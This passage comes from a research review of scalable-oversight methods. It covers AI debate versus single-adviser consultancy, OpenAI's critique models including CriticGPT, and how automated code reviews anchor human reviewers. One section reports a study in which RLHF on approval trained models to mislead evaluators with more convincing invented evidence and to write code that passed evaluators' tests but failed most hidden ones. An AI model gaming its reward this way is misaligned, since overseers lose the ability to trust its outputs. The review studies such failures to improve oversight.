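| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

The 10-point advantage with human advisers is only just significant (p = 0.04), with a 95% interval of about zero to 20 points. Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy several months into the project, when the mix of participants had changed. Khan and colleagues provide stronger evidence, with p = 0.001 for judges who read finished transcripts and p = 0.048 for judges who could question the advisers. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, but they answered a different set of questions.

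In the earlier study, debate showed no advantage with GPT-4, probably because GPT-4 argued badly. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as the human advisers and often repeated itself. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

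Even when judges were highly accurate, their probabilities were not always useful. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. Judges did better than that in debates between people, averaging −0.89, but worse in the other three conditions, where averages ranged from −1.16 to −1.24. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of this, but without it those averages would still be about −1, because judges were too confident when they were wrong. In Khan and colleagues' debates, confidence was a better guide to accuracy. Judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those were right.

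### What an opponent adds

In a debate, the judge can see how a second adviser who knows the story responds to each claim. If one adviser quotes a sentence misleadingly, the other can quote the sentence that follows it. If a claim goes unanswered, the judge has some reason to believe it. With a single adviser, the judge has to guess what evidence to ask for, and if the adviser produces no contrary evidence, she can't tell whether none exists or the adviser is withholding it.

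Both teams found this problem when they reviewed judges' mistakes. The judge had failed to get key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, and in 74% of those in Khan and colleagues'. In the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the most common fault (67%) was that the adviser defending the right answer chose poor quotations. More skilled advisers could choose better quotations in debates, but in consultancies they would also be better at hiding evidence.

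The comparison groups help explain why the short arguments failed. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus quotations with quotations alone, and those quotations already supported both answers, so their comparison group had much of what a debate provides. Khan and colleagues compared debate with a single adviser or with no help at all. The closest equivalent in the single-turn study is the 5-point gain from adding quotations to the story.

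Quotations seem to matter more than argument. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, it was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Of the 16 human judges who returned a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. This agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that evidence without the AI's reasoning helped less-practised raters most.

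Length and interaction seem to matter less. Human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that an AI judge did equally well with one-turn and two-turn debates. It also tested showing the judge separate cases from two consultants who did not respond to each other. On harder questions, accuracy was 56.7% with one consultant, 62.0% with two separate ones and 65.7% with a debate. On easier questions it was 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Most of the gain over a single consultant came from hearing a case for each answer, and letting the advisers respond to each other added at most a few points. AI judges may respond differently from people, but these results make it doubtful that a third round would have made the short arguments effective.

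### When the judge can read the text

Debate may help only because the researchers hide the story from the judge. People with unlimited access to it answer at least 89% of such questions correctly, so a judge with enough time to read it gains nothing from a debate that brings her accuracy to 88%. Khan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method depends on verified quotations. Without them, an adviser could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not detect it.

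Bowman and colleagues' results count against the broader claim that AI help is useful only to people who lack the text. Their participants had the story but could not find the relevant passages in five minutes, so the model still raised their accuracy by 28 points. The evidence for debate is weaker. In Parrish and colleagues' studies, judges could look at the story, and they did no better with arguments and quotations than with quotations alone. The debate display also did not help Google DeepMind's fact-checkers, who could search the web. None of these experiments tested the objection directly by randomly varying judges' access to the text while keeping the debates the same.

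### Disputed claims and newer models

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19 instead of questions about hidden stories. The researchers recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on the disease, so judges began with opinions of their own. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two AI advisers and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consulting a single one (p < 0.01 for the difference in final accuracy). The advantage of debate over a single adviser therefore does not require a hidden text. The benefit was greatest among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, whose beliefs most needed correcting, debate mainly reduced overconfidence.

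*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports a benefit for human judges. Its debaters wrote their turns at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges may favour whoever speaks second.

A single persuasive adviser remains a risk. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when people were unsure, AI models were as persuasive when arguing for false answers as for true ones. False arguments were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But confidence gave limited protection, because 45% of the answers people held with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The models were more persuasive than human advisers and gained less from arguing for the true answer.

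However, debate has not shown an advantage over open consultancy, in which a good model argues for the answer it considers right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared open consultancy with showing people opposing arguments and with having the model guide their research. Neither alternative improved accuracy overall. Its authors know of no published method that has beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

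The team-accuracy formula helps explain why. Judges rejected wrong advice from human consultants 60% of the time in Michael and colleagues' study. If right and wrong advice were equally common, their overall accuracy of 74% implies that they accepted right advice about 88% of the time. For an adviser who is right with probability p, the judge's accuracy would be

T = 0.88p + 0.60(1 − p)

If judges' habits stayed the same, consultancy would match debate's 84% accuracy with an adviser who was right about 86% of the time, and would do better than debate with a more accurate adviser. Debate is therefore most useful when an adviser is often wrong or may be deliberately misleading. In Khan and colleagues' study, an AI judge that read the stories answered 92.5% of questions correctly, more than individual people did by reading debates. People did better than this AI judge only when the researchers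 pooled several people's answers and weighted them by confidence, which raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%.

### Training a model to win approval

An adviser can mislead people without being told to defend a wrong answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined whether reinforcement learning from human feedback could unintentionally train a model to mislead people. They trained a small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers. Its reward came from a second model that predicted human approval. One version of this second model was trained on people's judgements of arguments in Khan and colleagues' study, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies.

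Wen and colleagues then hired 35 evaluators, who had three minutes with the story to decide whether the model's answer was right. In a parallel experiment, they trained another model to write programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They rewarded this model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot had written only a few simple tests.

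| Effect of training | Questions, rewarded by judgements of arguments | Questions, rewarded by Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so most of the rise in approval did not come from better outputs. The figures for wrong outputs come from problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems cannot explain the increase. Carelessness cannot explain it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes per question both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

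In the first column, approval rose by 6 points and errors by almost 16. This is possible only if evaluators accepted more wrong answers and also rejected more right ones, the latter by about 5 in every 100 answers judged. Training had made it harder for them to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the other two columns, almost all of the extra errors were wrong outputs that people accepted.

Before training, the model sometimes began an argument by defending one answer and ended it by defending the other. Afterwards it contradicted itself less, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Contradictions often alert readers to a wrong explanation, so such training could remove one of people's best ways to spot one. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared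 with 58.3% for the program the model had written before training.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The experiment used small models and short time limits, and the effect might be smaller or larger with more capable models or more patient evaluators.

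An assistant that explains or criticises another model's work could also earn more reward by becoming more persuasive if developers rewarded it whenever raters agreed with it or liked its help. The raters' approval would then make it look more useful. Developers can avoid this by testing whether raters reach the right answer with its help in cases where the answer is known. Where the answer is not known, having a second assistant argue against the first may partly substitute for this test. In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, selecting more persuasive arguments made judges less accurate with a single consultant but more accurate with two debaters.

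## OpenAI's critic model and the contractors who reviewed code with it

OpenAI has given raters a different kind of assistant, which looks for faults in an answer instead of arguing for it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write critiques of summaries and tested whether these helped the company's contractors find flaws. Each summary covered one aspect of a story or article. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

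### Critiques of summaries

Contractors critiqued summaries written by the model, by people who had tried to write a good one, and by people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. They read as much of the summarized text as they needed and wrote every critique they could think of. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by the model and could click a button to copy one into their own list and edit it.

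| Result | Without the model's critiques | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which contractors found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid critiques per misleading summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

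The last row is calculated from the two above it.

With the model's help, contractors found about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though contractors also found more major ones. They took most of their critiques directly from the model and edited only 15.3% of those they used.

The increase from 54% to 78% does not establish that contractors were better at judging the summaries, because the researchers had the model write critiques even when a summary was perfect. Some of its critiques were also trivial or wrong. In one random sample, all five critiques of a summary were about the use of "principals" instead of "principles", and two gave the wrong correction.

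The deliberate flaws are a firmer test because the contractors who wrote them knew what they were. Saunders and colleagues asked these contractors to check whether the other contractors' critiques mentioned the flaw, and to judge whether each critique was valid. The 18-point increase in flaws found has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32 points, so the assistance probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

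The authors judged about the same share of critiques valid with the model's help as without it, so the model did not make contractors noticeably less discriminating. But contractors wrote more critiques with its help, so the number of invalid ones also rose, by about 0.16 per summary. The extra valid critiques may be worth the extra invalid ones if a rater only has to list possible faults for someone else to check. If she also has to rate the answer, the invalid critiques could lower the rating of good work.

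This check covered only summaries with a deliberate flaw, so it could not measure how often the model's critiques led contractors to criticise sound summaries. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a good critique of a poor answer.

The researchers had first tried a test closer to a rater's usual job, in which contractors chose the better of two summaries. They treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the right answer. Critiques written by people significantly improved contractors' choices, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small and could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped this test because it needed much more labelling to detect an effect. Summaries also left little room for improvement, since contractors could evaluate one in about ten minutes.

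Saunders and colleagues found that their model was better at predicting whether a summary was flawed than at writing a critique that identified the flaw, and this difference did not shrink in larger models. A rater should therefore not treat the lack of a convincing critique as proof that a summary is sound.

### Training a critic on inserted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code with a much more capable model. CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, reads a programming request and ChatGPT's answer, then quotes parts of the code and comments on the problems in them.

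One request was for a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that users could get around this by giving another directory a similar name, such as "/safedir2". It also warned that opening the file only for reading could create vulnerabilities. The paper acknowledges that CriticGPT overstated how serious its other points were.

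To begin training the critic model, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. To keep the bugs difficult, OpenAI asked them to confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. The same contractors then compared three AI critiques of the altered program with their own description of the bug. They rated each critique's overall quality and whether it mentioned the inserted bug, missed any other serious problem, or contained nitpicks or invented bugs.

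OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. By the paper's rough extrapolation, this training improved performance on inserted bugs about as much as a 30-fold increase in the computing power used for the model's initial training would have.

A contractor who inserted a bug herself can check whether a critique found it, so she is less likely to reward a critique merely for being convincing. Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique found the inserted bug than about whether it was thorough or contained nitpicks.

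However, this protects only against missing the inserted bug. The contractor has no prepared answer to check CriticGPT's other comments against, so training could still reward a false claim that sounds plausible. Inserted bugs also differ from the errors ChatGPT makes naturally. Before the researchers added the search described below, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Raters who relied on it to list every problem could miss these errors.

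### Bugs found and bugs invented

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but it is also more likely to include a nitpick or a bug that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues control this balance with a search. They force CriticGPT to start by quoting part of the program, generate four versions of the quotation and comment, and keep the two that the reward model scores highest. They then force a further quotation after each of these, and repeat the process until they have 28 critiques. The search returns the critique with the highest value of

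S = R + λn

where R is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages quoted, and λ is a number the researchers set. A higher λ favours longer critiques.

For example, suppose a critique with two comments has R = 3 and one with five comments has R = 2. The shorter critique scores higher when λ is 0.2 (3.4 to 3.0), but the longer one scores higher when λ is 0.5 (4.5 to 4.0). The settings tested in the paper gave averages of two to five comments, with four as the default.

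Across these settings, CriticGPT's more thorough critiques also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues do not know which trade-off would be best for training. To find out, they would have to collect raters' feedback separately at each setting and compare the resulting models, which they considered too expensive.

### Reviews that began with the critic's comments

OpenAI recruited reviewers from the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the programs they reviewed. They took a median of about 50 minutes per review and could run the code and consult manuals. When they had assistance, the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often deleted these comments or left them unchanged, and less often reworded them or added their own.

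CriticGPT's comments stay in the review unless the contractor deletes them, whereas in the 2022 summary experiment a critique entered the contractor's list only if she clicked on it. A tired or hurried reviewer would therefore tend to keep the AI's suggestions in the 2024 design and leave them out in the 2022 one. Neither paper compared the two designs. In both, as in Google DeepMind's test, contractors could read the AI's work first, so the results could reflect either anchoring or trust.

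Other contractors rated the finished reviews without knowing whether a person, an AI or both had written them. They saw a description of a known bug in each program.

CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors working alone. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to the difficulty of the bugs and gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular software libraries. CriticGPT also had an advantage because it was trained on bugs of this kind, but that cannot fully explain the difference, since ChatGPT, which had no such training, also caught many more than the contractors did.

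The researchers tested what they call teams, each a contractor working with CriticGPT, on programs in which an earlier rater had found a clear bug. The teams' reviews were substantially more thorough than those of contractors alone, but no more thorough than those of CriticGPT alone. The teams reported fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors alone.

Contractors deleted comments more often than they added anything, which helps explain these results. Deleting a comment can remove an invented bug, but a team can be more thorough than the critic only if the contractor adds something. Assisted reviews contained more false and trivial claims than unassisted ones, a sign of overreliance, since contractors submitted claims they would probably not have made alone. The paper does not report what share of CriticGPT's invented bugs contractors kept, which would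 be a more direct measure.

### Two readings of the same result

McAleese and colleagues say the teams moved beyond CriticGPT's trade-off curve. In their review of earlier work at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues say CriticGPT could not help the team exceed the AI's own performance. Both statements can be true because they refer to different measures.

Suppose that, of every 100 reviews the critic writes at its default setting, 70 are thorough and 40 contain a false or trivial claim. At a setting that favours shorter critiques, 55 are thorough and 25 contain such a claim. If contractors working with the critic produce 68 thorough reviews and 25 with such a claim, they have moved beyond the critic's trade-off curve, because the critic alone cannot be that thorough with so few false or trivial claims. But they are still slightly less thorough than the critic alone at its default setting.

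In this hypothetical example, a developer should prefer the team if avoiding 15 reviews with a false or trivial claim matters more than losing 2 thorough ones, and the gain justifies the contractors' time. Someone checking code for a dangerous security flaw might choose the critic alone and accept more false alarms. If the reviews are used to train a model, the team might be better, because a false alarm could penalise a correct program.

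OpenAI told the raters to favour reviews that were accurate, thorough, concise and free of nitpicks, so their overall preferences take both thoroughness and false claims into account. They preferred CriticGPT's reviews to unassisted contractors' reviews 62.8% of the time, and the teams' reviews to unassisted contractors' reviews 60.4% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of more than 2 points, so the small difference could easily be chance. These preferences show no sign that the teams improved on CriticGPT, which supports Google DeepMind's reading.

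OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is the rate at which contractors preferred the assisted review. Each tie counted as half a win, so the rate would have been 50% if help had made no difference. The 60% figure does not mean that assisted contractors were right 60% of the time or that they found 60% more bugs.

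These comparisons are all between written reviews, but a rater usually has to decide which answer is better. McAleese and colleagues tested this decision on programming-competition problems, where automated tests established the right answer. Contractors saw one program that passed the tests and one that failed, along with an AI critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose and could not run the code.

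The critiques did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers had generated many programs to find correct solutions to such hard problems, and they suspect that a critic given much less computing power could not find the bugs in the incorrect programs. They used an early critic without the search, so the final version of CriticGPT might have done better. Still, this was the paper's only direct test of whether critiques helped people choose the right answer, and the result was similar to that of the earlier test with pairs of summaries.

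### Answers that a rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique available. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In separate second reviews without critiques, contractors gave 6% of "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating.

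The fourfold difference doesn't measure how much the critiques helped. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% apparently covers "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT tends to flag bad answers, contractors would rate more of the flagged answers poorly even without seeing its critiques.

How much of the difference this selection could explain depends on f, the share of "flawless" answers that CriticGPT flagged. Suppose that it flagged every answer that a second contractor would have rated poorly without a critique. The rate of poor ratings among flagged answers, still without critiques, would then be

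6% ÷ f

If CriticGPT flagged 25% of the answers, this rate would be 24%, and selection could explain the whole difference. If it flagged half of them, selection could explain a rate of at most 12%, and the other 12 points would have to come from contractors reading the critiques. The paper does not report what share of the answers CriticGPT flagged.

Reading a critique could also raise the rate by pointing a contractor to a real error she would have missed, or by persuading her to penalise an answer that was fine. The researchers had no independent record of which answers contained serious errors, so they could not separate detection from anchoring.

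A better experiment would give the same flagged answers to two groups of contractors and show the critiques to only one group, which would remove the effect of selection. Experts could then decide which of the reported problems were real. The researchers could also attach false critiques to correct answers and count how often contractors accepted them.

In the remaining 76% of reviews, contractors did not report a serious problem, which is some evidence that they did not simply follow the critic. But they may still have accepted false objections in some of the 24%. The contractors' own errors also affect the 6%, because a second rating made without a critique is no more authoritative than the first.

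News coverage left out how the researchers had selected the answers. SiliconANGLE (2024), for example, reported that CriticGPT had found errors in 24% of the "flawless" data. That figure applies only to the answers CriticGPT flagged, so if it flagged half of the data, contractors confirmed a serious problem in 12% of the total. CriticGPT could still be useful for choosing which answers to recheck, even if selection explains much of the result. When the researchers prioritized the answers whose critiques had the highest reward-model scores, they caught more problems and saw fewer invented ones.

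### Later evidence on critics and suggestions

Experiments since 2024 have strengthened the concern about anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested AI suggestions with 410 people who were labelling text on subjective questions. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident. People often adopted the suggested labels, which shifted the overall distribution of labels towards the AI's. When the researchers assessed the AI against these labels, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. An evaluation of a critic model could have the same problem if the people who decide whether its claims are true have already read them. However, because the questions were subjective, the change in labels does not show that people made more mistakes.

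*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a study of academic peer review, tested a full critique instead of a suggested label. Four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average changed only from 5.75 to 5.25, but the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrank from 5 points to 1. With one paper and four people, this could be chance, and reviewers may also agree because a good critique pointed them to the same real faults. The study leaves open how to design critiques that help reviewers without anchoring them too strongly.

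AI critiques have continued to compare well with people's. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), four of the paper's authors rated critiques of planned behavioural experiments by importance and validity. Critiques from two AI systems averaged 2.31 and 2.44, while those from people averaged 1.53. A rating of 2 or more counted as high quality. But nobody in this comparison used the critiques to judge a plan, so the results do not show whether the critiques would help a human reviewer.

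Another possible remedy is to critique the critiques. Saunders and colleagues had suggested training assistants to do this, and *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that it worked in experiments with human and AI critics. The paper suggests that each further level of critique moves people's attention from specific details to general principles, which makes the judgement easier. This may be less useful in code review, where the fault is often a detail.

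*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes an automated reviewer that OpenAI now runs on every code change its developers propose. Trębacz also worked on CriticGPT, which was given only short pieces of code. The newer system can examine the whole codebase, which worked significantly better than showing it only the changed lines. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews were positive, but these reactions measure approval, and developers cannot react to a bug that both they and the reviewer missed. Trębacz names overreliance by developers as one of the new risks.

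## Developers who start from an automated code review

OpenAI's contractors began with a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, but the experiment did not measure whether those comments changed where they looked for bugs. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied this with 29 developers, who had a median of ten years' programming experience. The researchers prepared Java and Python versions of six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, and inserted 48 issues across the 12 versions. About 70% of the issues, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain. The rest made the programs behave incorrectly. For example, a number converter used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which need base 16.

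The researchers asked each developer to review three programs: one alone, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a complete review that listed every issue inserted into the program. To simulate a future AI that finds every important issue, they wrote the complete review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told developers it was automated. In both assisted conditions, the supplied comments stayed in the final review unless the developer deleted them. Not everyone finished, so the researchers selected 72 reviews, 24 per condition, with the same programs in each condition.

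| Result | Developer alone | Started from GPT-4's review | Started from the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues the developer added (mean) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Inserted issues in the final review (usual result) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
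| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

The added issues in the two assisted conditions are the final total minus the supplied issues that developers kept.

Developers reported significantly more issues when they started from GPT-4's review, but neither kind of review made a significant difference to how long they took. The researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. Even a complete review takes time to use, because developers have to read each comment and check it against the code. Developers' confidence in their reviews was also about the same in all three conditions.

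### What developers kept and what they missed

The paper reports that developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had identified, but its means (7.1 of 8.8 issues kept) imply about 81%, and it doesn't explain the difference. The researchers probably averaged the percentages kept in each review, which gives short reviews as much weight as long ones. If one developer keeps all of 4 comments and another keeps 7 of 14, the average of the two percentages is 75%, but together they kept 11 of 18 comments, or 61%. GPT-4's reviews ranged from no issues to 14, so a gap of 8 points could easily arise if developers deleted a larger share of the comments in long ones. The 81% figure is the better estimate of how often developers kept a comment.

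Keeping a correct comment is not overreliance, and the researchers did not plant any false ones. Developers were somewhat selective, deleting almost nothing from the complete review but about one in five of the issues in GPT-4's, although both looked AI-generated. GPT-4's reviews were also longer and contained more trivial points, which gave developers more to delete.

Two other developers rated how serious the issues were, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The inserted issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues that developers found alone averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's additional issues averaged 1.6. One of GPT-4's comments praised a method's logic and suggested that it might benefit from explanatory notes. The two raters agreed only modestly (a weighted kappa of 0.315, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between these averages mean little, but the inserted issues were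 clearly more serious than the rest.

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the inserted issues on average. Developers who started from them ended with a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. If they had also found half of the issues that GPT-4 missed, they would have ended with

0.42 + (0.58 × 0.50) = 71%

Tufano and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's review discouraged developers from looking for more issues. But the issues GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find, in which case we would expect a figure below 71% even without anchoring.

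The study also has too little data to show that GPT-4's review made no difference. In the paper's regression, developers had almost the same odds of reporting an inserted issue with the review as without it, but the 95% interval runs from half to twice the odds without the review. If half of developers find an issue alone, between about 33% and 66% could find it with the review. The interval is probably too narrow, because the regression treats issues found by the same developer as independent.

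### Drawn to the comments or satisfied with them

The paper's main evidence of anchoring is where developers commented. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in all three conditions, but developers who worked alone commented on 484 distinct lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's review. In one program, three developers working alone raised eight issues in places that neither of the other two had marked, while three who started from GPT-4's review raised only three such issues. Tufano and colleagues conclude that an automated review makes people concentrate on the lines it flags.

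However, some of this convergence is automatic. Two developers who keep the same supplied comments will both mark the lines those comments cover, even if they search the rest of the program as carefully as they would have alone. Kept comments made up 60% of the issues in the reviews that started from GPT-4's. Each program had two reviews per condition on average. If two developers keep the same comments, and these cover 60% of the lines each of them marks, together they will mark 30% fewer distinct lines than two developers who mark entirely different lines. The same calculation for the complete review gives 21%. The actual shortfalls compared with developers working alone were 23% and 16%, so shared comments could explain the whole difference.

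The convergence still matters to a team that assigns two reviewers to catch more problems, because the second reviewer adds less if both start from the same automated review.

Developers may also have stopped searching because they felt they already had enough comments. Unlike anchoring, this would depend on how many comments they received, not on where those comments pointed. The results give little support to this explanation, because developers aiming for a certain number of issues would have ended with similar totals, but the totals ranged from 7.7 to 11.8.

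The complete review provides a better test because it already listed every inserted issue, so the 5.6 issues developers added on average were all different ones. Developers working alone reported 7.7 issues, of which about 2 were inserted (half of an average of 4), leaving about 5.7. Starting with four comments therefore did not noticeably reduce the number of other issues they found. Developers who started from GPT-4's review added 4.7, but its longer list would have included some issues they would have found on their own. These averages are uncertain by two or three issues in either direction, so a moderate effect is still possible. Developers also spent no less time on assisted reviews, which is some evidence that they didn't finish early.

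Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving two groups the same number of comments about different parts of a program. If comments attract attention, each group's own additions should cluster around the parts it was shown. If people stop when they have enough, the number of comments should matter but their location should not. A simpler test, possible with the existing data, would be to check whether developers who saw GPT-4's review found fewer of the issues it had missed than developers working alone. This would show whether the review did any harm, but the paper does not report the comparison. The paper recommends showing the automated review only after developers have written their own, which would help with either problem.

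### One comment by another reviewer

Comments from human reviewers could influence developers in the same way. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review a code change with an earlier reviewer's comment about a bug either visible or hidden. The change contained another bug of the same type and one of a different type. The researchers expected the comment to help developers find the similar bug and distract them from the other one.

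Spadini and colleagues used two code changes, which gave them four bugs to compare. For three of these, reading an existing review comment made no detectable difference to whether developers found the bug. The fourth was a missing check for a null (empty) value, which reviewers don't usually look for. Developers who had read a comment about one such bug were much more likely to find another, and no less likely to find the bug of a different type. The researchers conclude that existing comments act as useful reminders. In a separate psychological test, about 70% of the developers had shown availability bias, a tendency to be influenced by whatever comes easily to mind, but this did not noticeably harm their reviews.

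The result is only limited evidence against distraction because the groups were small. With two code changes and two conditions, each comparison had about 21 developers per group. Groups of that size can reliably reveal only differences of about 40 percentage points or more, so the comment could have distracted a fair number of developers without the researchers detecting it.

The task also differed from Tufano and colleagues' in ways that would make anchoring less likely. Developers saw one comment instead of about nine, and they wrote their own review instead of editing an existing one. The comment described a type of bug that appeared again elsewhere, which gave them a reason to search the rest of the code, whereas many of GPT-4's comments concerned a single place. Neither experiment showed that supplied comments make people miss serious bugs they would otherwise have found.

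### Better automated reviewers

No experiment appears to have repeated Tufano and colleagues' design with newer models. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, still cite the original experiment as the controlled evidence on how automated reviews affect reviewers. Their own study tests AI reviewers alone, on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5, the best model, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

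As models improve, the complete-review condition becomes a better guide to what will happen. Developers kept practically all of the AI's comments, so a more accurate AI reviewer should lead to more accurate final reviews, even if people add nothing. The remaining risk is that people overlook what the AI misses. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers do worse on large changes and on bugs that depend on code elsewhere in the project, and that their performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code. To find such bugs, a reviewer has to look beyond the lines the AI flagged. The complete-review condition cannot show whether developers would do this for serious bugs, because the review already included all the inserted ones.

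### Automated reviews at work

Records from working teams cover far more reviews than these experiments, but they can't establish what the AI caused, because the changes it reviewed weren't chosen at random. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) examined 4,335 pull requests (proposed code changes that other developers review before they become part of the software) at Beko, a home-appliance company. Of these, 1,568 came after the company introduced an automated reviewer based on GPT-4.

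Developers labelled 73.8% of the automated comments on their code "resolved", which under company policy meant they had implemented the suggestion. This suggests that many comments were useful, but the label does not establish that a suggestion was right or that the change improved the code. The company made labels compulsory only after introducing the tool, so there is no earlier figure for comments by people. Most developers who answered a survey noticed a minor improvement in quality.

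The average time to close a pull request rose 42%, from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The trend varied between projects, and other things that changed over the same period, such as deadlines or the size of the changes, could have contributed. Still, there is no sign in these records, or in the controlled experiment, that automated reviews save time. Similarly, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company in which those who used AI for reviews had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This correlation could hide a benefit if the most overloaded developers were the most likely to use AI.

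Developers may want the AI's comments first, even though this exposes them to the AI's view before they have formed their own. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two tools, one that presented a review at the start and one that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the review at the start, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

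Developers of open-source software accept far fewer suggestions. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of the 25,673 from people. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted only if the later code was closer to it than to the original and the change remained in the final software. The gap was almost as wide for suggestions about defects (16.7% against 53.7%) as for suggestions about general improvements, so a difference in the importance of the topics raised doesn't fully explain it.

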